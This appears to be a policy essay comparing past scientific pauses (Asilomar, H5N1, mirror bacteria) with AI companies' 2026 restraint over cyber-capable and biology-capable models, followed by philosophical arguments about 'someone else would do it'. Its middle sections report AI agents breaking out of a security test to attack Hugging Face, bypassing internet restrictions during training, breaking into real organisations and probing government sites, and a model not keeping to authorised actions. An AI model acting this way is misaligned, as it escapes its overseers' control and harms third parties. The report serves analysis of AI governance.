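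About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments, and to keep postponing a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

As far as anyone knows, civilian scientists respected the pause. It lasted only about seven months and covered only some of their work, and few laboratories could yet do the experiments. Scientists were competing mainly for discoveries, which they had to publish to get any credit, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to keep the result secret or admit what they had done. Little money was at stake, because companies had yet to sell any products made with the technique.

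Soviet weapons scientists had no such reason to stop. They were starting to use molecular genetics for military purposes at around the same time, and they could be rewarded for it without publishing. The Asilomar meeting covered accidents but not biological warfare, so even perfect compliance with its rules would not have addressed the greater danger.

Asilomar is good evidence that restraint can spread through a scientific community, but weaker evidence that restraint prevented a disaster. Experience with recombinant DNA soon convinced most biologists that they had overestimated the risks, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. The pause did little harm, even though many of the fears behind it were probably mistaken, because it was short and ended in workable rules.

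### The pauses on bird flu research

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which natural changes might signal a coming pandemic. Other scientists feared that such a virus might escape or that someone would misuse the results.

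In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. They continued to monitor outbreaks and develop vaccines. The pause eventually lasted about a year and ended in countries that had decided how to regulate the work. Researchers who depended on US funding had to wait a little longer for new rules.

The pause was easier to arrange because the leading competitors, Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced it together, so neither had to worry much that the other would publish the next result first. They also had a good reason to act before governments did, since a voluntary pause might prevent a permanent ban.

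American officials imposed a second pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories. They stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. They also asked privately funded scientists to stop such work voluntarily. They later exempted some projects, and in December 2017 they ended the pause and began reviewing proposals case by case. Other countries don't seem to have halted their own funding in response.

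President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025, and that July NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, according to Reason (2025). The July 2026 policy replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Foreign laboratories deciding whether to follow the American example could reasonably have waited to see whether it would last.

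The new policy covers research that could make a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as prohibiting the kind of experiment that Fouchier and Kawaoka did. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which is a strong threat to a university laboratory that depends on grants.

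Losing federal funding is a much weaker threat to a company that has never asked for it. The United States Government (2026) concedes in a footnote that stopping all of this research would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must report any such work they do with private funds, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. The policy also calls for the research to end worldwide, but it has little power over foreign scientists who don't use American money.

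Stopping may also weaken defences. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the policy could take away research the country needs to detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training. The policy still allows researchers to develop vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and an independent panel will review borderline projects. ASM's concern is more serious if scientists avoid useful work because they can't predict what the panel will decide.

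### Giving up mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built artificially from the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it, that most antibiotics wouldn't work on it, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies.

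For a while, mirror bacteria looked like an exciting project. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose them as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. The foundation awarded $4 million for such work that year, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

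Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity risks, including this one, Ornes reports. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The group included two Nobel laureates and people who had spent years working towards the technology, two of its members wrote in Think Global Health. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biochemist who had worked on mirror life, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that if scientists waited for something to happen, "it will already be too late."

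They stopped pursuing the organism but did not give up all mirror-image chemistry. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made with them can last longer. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by scientists at the National University of Singapore.

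The restraint has spread well so far. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the American, Chinese and European projects, and that several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to build a mirror bacterium. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the American policy of July 2026 lists mirror organisms among the research the government will not fund.

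No binding international ban exists yet, and many restrictions apply only to particular funders. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted by Ireland, is disappointed that the main scientific bodies haven't declared a moratorium on work that would lead directly to mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders could prepare the way for government action. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes using existing agreements among biology funders to cut off funding for the riskiest projects.

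Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the warning. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and probably wouldn't survive well. Nobody can settle the question completely without making the organism. But even a scientist who thinks Ellington is probably right might be willing to stop, because mirror bacteria have few uses and could do enormous harm.

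People disagree more about how early to stop. Tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper could also bring mirror bacteria closer, so banning the tools would hold back medicine. The underlying science is also advancing. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, made of ordinary rather than mirror-image parts, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March that further progress could enable more people to attempt mirror life, according to BBC Science Focus.

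The agreement has not faced a serious test. In 2024 its supporters thought mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has yet had to refuse a finished organism or watch a rival get close to one. Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten that time considerably. If he is right, AI companies could weaken one of the more promising examples of restraint in biology.

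### When restraint spreads

The table compares the four cases with the decision facing AI companies.

| Capability | Who had to stop | Value of continuing | How easily someone could cheat | Distance from use | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A few governments | Military | Easily, in secret laboratories | Already built | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
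| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small scientific field | Scientific, with commercial promise | Hard for anyone who wanted to publish | Early experiments | Civilian scientists joined, but Soviet weapons scientists did not |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | A few specialist laboratories | Scientific and medical | Hard for anyone who wanted to publish | Already demonstrated in ferrets | The leading laboratories paused together |
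| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few research groups and their funders | Very little beyond scientific interest | Probably hard for now, given the scale of work needed | 10 to 30 years | Known projects shrank or ended |
| Dangerous AI biology, 2026 | A few large developers and many smaller ones | Commercial, medical and possibly military | Easily, inside a company | Partly in use | |

Restraint seems to have spread best when people had little to gain from cheating in secret. Having few rivals is clearly not enough to secure restraint, since the biological weapons case had few important actors and the worst cheating. The Soviet Union differed from the civilian laboratories mainly in what it wanted. A scientist has to reveal a forbidden experiment to get credit for it, while an army may prefer to keep one secret until a war.

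Four cases can't establish this as a rule. Mirror bacteria, for example, have little commercial value and are many years away, so it is impossible to tell which of these facts made them easier to give up. The cases are also not a random sample. People remember Asilomar partly because so many scientists took part, while an appeal that every laboratory ignored might have left hardly any record.

Some successes are probably missing from the record too, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea rarely writes a paper about it. Some apparent successes may be failures that nobody has discovered. If the Soviet scientist had not defected in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success of American restraint for several more years.

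AI biology shares some of the features that made restraint easier. A few large companies matter most at the frontier, and their leaders know one another. A company that wants to sell a dangerous capability has to put it into a product, which gives outsiders some chance of finding it. Companies have also not yet developed some capabilities. If Anthropic is right that its models fall short of CB-2, its customers do not yet depend on capabilities beyond that threshold, and the company could still promise not to cross it.

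In other ways the comparison is discouraging. AI companies have far more to gain by continuing than the flu researchers did, and makers of open-weight models can reach a capability soon after the leaders do. A company can also use a dangerous model privately to design drugs, then sell them without revealing everything the model can do, so the need to publish or sell does not expose all cheating.

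Cutting off grants worked on university laboratories, but it would have little effect on companies that raise billions of dollars from investors. The American policy of 2026 doesn't attempt it. It generally permits purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. A White House group will monitor developments instead.

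Suppose Anthropic stopped selling its most capable biology models but kept using them in its own laboratories to develop vaccines. Its rivals might suspect it of keeping the best capability for itself, much as Soviet officials could suspect the American defensive programme. A promise to do only defensive work would not reassure them without independent inspection.

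## What happened when AI companies held back

Several AI companies held back in 2026 too, for weeks or months at a time. The most deliberate case was in computer security. Anthropic built its first Mythos models early in the year and decided they were too dangerous to release to the public. It let selected organisations use them to repair software, then released a model of the same class to everyone in June. No disaster had forced Anthropic to do this, so it is the closest thing to a real test of a leading company choosing restraint.

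### The delayed release of Mythos

Mythos was good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that the first version, Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar.

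| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Glasswing, which starts with about 50 organisations |
| 30 April | British testers report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close behind Mythos Preview |
| May | The same testers find a newer version of Mythos Preview well ahead |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
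| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the public |
| Later in June | Anthropic withdraws its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US government order, then restores them once the government relents |
| August | The Chinese company Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but delays publishing its weights |
| October | Anthropic says GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at writing exploits |

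In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which TheZvi reprinted, Amodei counts the delay from February. But the first Glasswing partners had only nine weeks between the announcement and the public release, and the second group had one week. By convention, people who find a software flaw wait 90 days before publishing it so its owner can fix it. Even a flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing would still have been within the 90 days when Fable 5 came out.

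The partners kept their advantage after the public release because they received Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions than Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026). Their head start would last until attackers got past Fable 5's safeguards or found an equally good model without safeguards.

### What defenders found and fixed

Large companies used the time to fix many flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times as many patches as usual.

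But the partners found flaws much faster than they fixed them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7% of the total. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the real numbers are probably much higher.

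Repairs were slowest in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Critics think this record is poor. In June, the security expert Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports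 and confirmed six, all of low severity.

The ledger makes Glasswing look worse than it was, because many of the 37,966 findings are possible flaws that nobody has confirmed, and some fixes are missing. In September, VulnCheck itself noticed that another Anthropic page listed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, which is still only about one in eight, nearly eight months after the project began.

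It is also unclear how many of these repairs needed Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations recorded a far higher number of serious flaws than usual in April and May, but points out that Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could already buy, helped companies patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks.

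Epoch AI found much clearer evidence that Mythos was better at writing exploits, the skill an attacker most needs. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to keep the model from the public, but a weaker reason to claim that defenders could not have started without it.

VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if owners repaired the flaws before attackers found them. The delay probably prevented some attacks, mostly on large companies with the staff to act on what they learned, but nobody can say how many.

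### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic had expected to be six to 18 months ahead of any rival's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Three weeks after the announcement, that estimate already looked wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference that could be due to chance.

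AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation. Epoch AI thinks some people underrated Mythos because they relied on tests of the early version. It estimates that the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in computer-security skills and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, though both estimates have wide margins of error. That would put Anthropic about four months ahead of OpenAI.

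Open-weight models were further behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, found that the best open model of June was about as good at security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In a joint British and American test in July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The best private models achieved it on about 20 with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

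Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It scored higher than Fable 5 on the CyberGym test (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)), but Epoch AI considers that test nearly useless for separating the best models, because they all score close to the maximum. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which later said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits (Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026)). Defenders therefore had about four months from the start of Glasswing until a developer that normally publishes its weights announced a comparable model.

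### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and offered less restricted versions to vetted defenders. Customers who wanted a very capable model in May could therefore buy one from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait, and part of the delay might have happened even if it had cared only about sales. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that the company was short of computing power. Claude's website had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, and a large new model would have added to the strain. Axios mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic in late April not to give Mythos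 to more organisations.

The end of the delay is harder to explain. Anthropic said on 22 May that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. Six days later it reported "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026)). On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It may have finished the safeguards in that week or accepted weaker ones than it had wanted.

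American officials feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals (SecureBio). Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). The government lifted its restrictions after the company added more safeguards (SC Media UK).

The safeguards look stronger now. In October Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 would carry out simulated multi-stage attacks. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With the blocks relaxed for vetted attack-testing teams, the model completed 34 of the 50 (Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026)). Anthropic ran this test itself, and a determined attacker would try more than 50 times.

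### Why a delay would achieve less in biology

A software company can patch a program in days, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen that quickly. The nine weeks that the first Glasswing partners had is less than the 100 days that governments hope a new vaccine will take.

Sharing what the model finds is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A description of a software flaw does users little harm once they have installed a patch, but a description of how a virus could evade human immunity would stay dangerous for years because no patch could make it safe. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, and a biological version of that size would give many people access to such information.

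A company might not know when to begin the delay. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that a jump in computer-security skill is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would usually take slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

Biology is easier in other respects. An attacker can use a stolen exploit the same afternoon but would still need months of laboratory work to use a biological design, so defenders would have some time even after a release. Suitable partners may also be easier to find. Amodei said at an event in June that drug companies already handle dangerous materials under their own rules, and that AI companies could build on those rules when deciding whom to trust.

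Glasswing worked best where the partners could act on the model's results themselves. Few of the people who would have to supply respirators or clean air could act on a biology model's results in the same way. A company that delayed such a model for four months and gave it only to researchers might learn of many weaknesses but have little protection against them.

### The pauses after the summer's accidents

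OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Path to Astra* that it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

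Anthropic also had accidents. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted outside security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street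 Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but restricted access at first, according to Business Today (2026). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. In the same remarks, he said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

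These releases show that OpenAI's pause was not enough to make its rivals stop releasing models, even though the reasons for it could apply to any of them. They aren't evidence that rivals sped up to exploit OpenAI's trouble, because a frontier model takes months to build and Google must have been working on Gemini 4 long before the pause.

The pauses are also weak evidence about voluntary restraint. OpenAI had to regain control of its agents after they attacked another company, whatever its rivals were doing. Both companies that held back did so for weeks and then resumed, and neither gave up a capability permanently. An AI company that paused its biology work only after a comparable accident might be too late to prevent an outbreak.

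### Whether rivals copied the restraint

When two companies adopt the same safety measure, one may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same law, scandal or commercial problem. The best-known example is safety frameworks, which 11 other companies adopted after Anthropic published one in September 2023.

However, governments were also asking for safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. California later made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, before the Seoul promises and the Californian law, so Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI more than it influenced the companies that waited until they had to act.

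Trusted access has also spread. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet people who want to use their models' restricted biological abilities. But OpenAI started a trusted-access trial for security work in February, when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, so it can't have got the idea from Glasswing. Vetting also lets a company sell a restricted ability to drug firms that would otherwise go elsewhere, so every developer has a reason to adopt it even without another company's example.

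OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic and let in embedded evaluators came soon after Amodei's, and is more likely to be a direct response. But OpenAI was already moving that way. Three days before Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted compulsory national safety rules, and the company badly needed to reassure people after the Hugging Face attack.

Z.ai is the most interesting follower because it usually lets anyone download its models. When it announced GLM-5.3, it gave access only to selected security partners and said it was delaying the release of the weights because of the danger. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for such a delay. Anthropic's example may have influenced the decision, although the attack on Hugging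 Face a few weeks earlier had alarmed the field.

Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, so it held back only on the release. Anthropic had set that example with Mythos, which it built first and restricted afterwards. No frontier developer appears to have publicly declined to develop a dangerous capability while its rivals continued, so there is no record of how rivals would respond.

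Some apparent refusals to follow a company that held back are very weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos, but Meta had nothing comparable to hold back. Muse Spark had scored zero on a test of complete simulated attacks, on which Mythos Preview scored 29.2%.

### Whether rivals copied the exceptions

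*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

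These conditions are better than nothing. The public announcement matters most, because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used the clause and could challenge its reasons. But OpenAI itself would decide whether its change made the world more dangerous, and a rival could trigger the clause fairly soon. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind in computer security. If the gap is similar in biology, OpenAI might have grounds to relax its strict safeguards after only that long.

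Under a clause like this, if one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its own in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Anthropic added a similar exception to its policy in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have thought of the idea independently, but a company that hopes others will copy its rules should expect them to copy its exceptions too.

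Competition may also be weakening biology safeguards. Amodei complains that rivals advertise more permissive models, but he names none of them and has an interest in presenting his company as the strict one. A more permissive model also isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a rival could win customers with a more accurate filter that blocks fewer harmless requests.

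## Whether "someone else would do it" is a justification

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such objections and will probably push the research harder.

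The philosopher Bernard Williams used this story in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" to challenge utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results overall. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would probably go more slowly. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to find this answer obviously right, while many people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

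Williams objected that utilitarians give no special weight to whether George does the work himself. Utilitarians also hold him responsible for what the other chemist would do in his place, a doctrine that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls "negative responsibility". Williams thought this left no room for integrity, because if George has built his life around certain convictions, he can't treat them as a minor consideration that other people's plans can outweigh at any moment.

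Utilitarians sometimes look for hidden consequences that would let George refuse the job. Taking it might make him miserable, or his example might encourage others to do the same. Williams thought neither would justify refusing on utilitarian grounds. Utilitarians should regard guilt about doing the right thing as irrational, so George's guilt should count for little or nothing. His decision is also too private to set a precedent, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

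### How a company differs from George

Rivals, legislators and job applicants see what a frontier developer such as Anthropic builds and how it explains its decisions, so the precedent effect that Williams dismissed in George's case could matter a great deal here.

George would also be filling an existing post, so the laboratory would employ the same number of chemists if he refused. A company that trains frontier models adds a laboratory to the field, using some money and researchers that would otherwise have gone to something else. It may also hurry its rivals, whereas George would probably slow his laboratory down. George can't rewrite the laboratory's rules, but a large company can ask for laws that bind its competitors as well as itself.

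"Someone else would do it" is therefore less convincing from a company than from George, because the company influences what the others do. That influence also gives the company a better reason to stay than George has, provided it uses the influence well.

An individual employee's position is much closer to George's. If an engineer turns down a job at a frontier developer, the company will usually hire another engineer. How much difference the refusal makes depends on how soon the company could find someone else and how well that person would do the work.

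### The no-difference argument

People who say that someone else would do it usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The harm will occur whether or not I act.
2. An act that changes no outcome is not wrong because of its outcome.
3. So I may act.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who defends his work on chemical and biological weapons by saying that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover is suspicious of this argument because it would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, since someone else will always be willing to take the job. But he is inclined to judge acts by their consequences, and he finds the argument hard to refute on that view.

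His main reply is that the scientist has overlooked some consequences. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the rival he would displace by accepting may not care whether his next project is useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues. The scientist could take the job and still campaign against such research, but most people would think him a hypocrite.

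Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired. This is roughly what a utilitarian might hope George would do. But the scientist would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine that much dishonesty to one part of their lives. Someone who despises himself for his work may also find it harder to behave well elsewhere.

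These side effects aren't always decisive. Glover accepts that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Hardly anyone would notice his refusal, whereas one by Bertrand Russell would have made news. A frontier developer's refusal would be much closer to Russell's in the attention it drew.

Some side effects also grow. Glover calls these spirals and gives the example of a small political party. If it wins few votes this year, people will think it has no chance, and even fewer will vote for it next time. Restraint among AI companies could collapse in the same way, because each company that abandons it makes the next more likely to do so.

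### A small chance that nobody else would

People who call a harm inevitable rarely mean that it is certain. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) shows why a small remaining chance of making a difference can matter. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, so that only every 25th purchase prompts another order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. On average that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

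If one of Kagan's customers stays at home, no other customer takes their place, so the butcher sells one fewer chicken. An AI company's rivals might do the work it gave up, so the benefit of stopping depends on the chance that they won't. Suppose a model would cause 10,000 deaths on average, and its developer is 95% sure that a rival would otherwise build one just as dangerous. Stopping would then have a 5% chance of preventing those deaths, which would save 500 lives on average. The developer would need a good reason to treat that benefit as zero.

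Kagan also imagines a light at the counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. A customer who saw it would know that buying this chicken would make a difference. Capability thresholds such as CB-2 are supposed to give AI companies a similar warning, but Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed that threshold, so it can't always tell when it has reached the warning point.

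Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this way of answering the no-difference argument. The average can mislead because, for example, if the butcher throws away a lot of unsold meat, one purchase may have almost no chance of changing his order. This is a more serious problem for shoppers than for frontier developers, because only a handful of companies train the best models. One of them leaving the field would be more like a supermarket chain giving up chicken than one customer doing so.

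### Whether an act can be wrong if it changes nothing

Suppose, though, that the harm really would be the same either way. Many philosophers still deny that this makes the act innocent.

Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each stealing one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still lose all their beans and are as hungry as they were the week before.

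Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is undetectable. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If ten companies each make an attack slightly easier, none can claim to have done nothing just because its contribution is too small to measure.

He doesn't apply the principle to all-or-nothing outcomes. If a candidate wins by 1,000 votes, no single vote for her changed the result. Some biological capabilities may be like this. Once anyone can download a model that explains how to do something dangerous, a second model with the same ability may add very little.

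Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* examines harms that people cause together, and considers the possibility that people have duties as a group. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its model, but together they could have prevented it. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference by itself, neither company did anything wrong.

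Kagan thinks it is unclear what a group's duty requires of one member when the others won't cooperate. This is a difficulty for millions of drivers or shoppers, who can't negotiate with one another. The heads of the leading AI companies can negotiate, so the duty could at least require each of them to try to reach an agreement.

Giving each person an equal share of the total can lead to the wrong choice. Kagan reports an example of Parfit's in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each counts five lives as his own share, the fifth rescuer should stay, even if he could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. Yet if he left, 26 people would be saved instead of 25. A company that credited itself with a fifth of the industry's medical discoveries could make the same mistake when deciding whether to stay.

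Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that people can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. Voters usually see their votes as real progress towards their candidate's victory, even if they know a single vote almost certainly won't decide the election, and Nefsky thinks they are getting something right. Roughly, an act can help as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. On this view, a developer that advances a dangerous capability while the outcome is still open helps to bring the danger about, even if its rivals' work would have been enough to cause it, and a developer that holds back can help to prevent it.

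James Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* rejects Nefsky's solution. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post about voting, grants that each vote for the winner contributes to the victory but doubts that this matters much morally. That doubt is reasonable, because a doctor who has to choose between casting an unnecessary vote and saving a patient should save the patient.

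But on Nefsky's account, the justification depends heavily on whether the capability is inevitable. A company that builds a capability does nothing to bring it about if it is certain to arrive anyway, but does help bring it about if there is still a chance that too few developers will pursue it.

### Three ways to defend an arms sale

In 2014, Hong Kong police used British tear gas against peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, said it hardly mattered where the gas came from, because "They could buy CS gas from the US." James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument.

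A minister who defends such a sale may mean that it did no extra harm, that it was the lesser evil, or that Britain was not complicit in what the police did. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence and would excuse something different.

| Defence | What the minister must show | What it would excuse |
|---|---|---|
| No extra harm | The police would have had as much gas, as soon and as cheaply, from someone else | Making the protesters worse off, but not profiting from their treatment |
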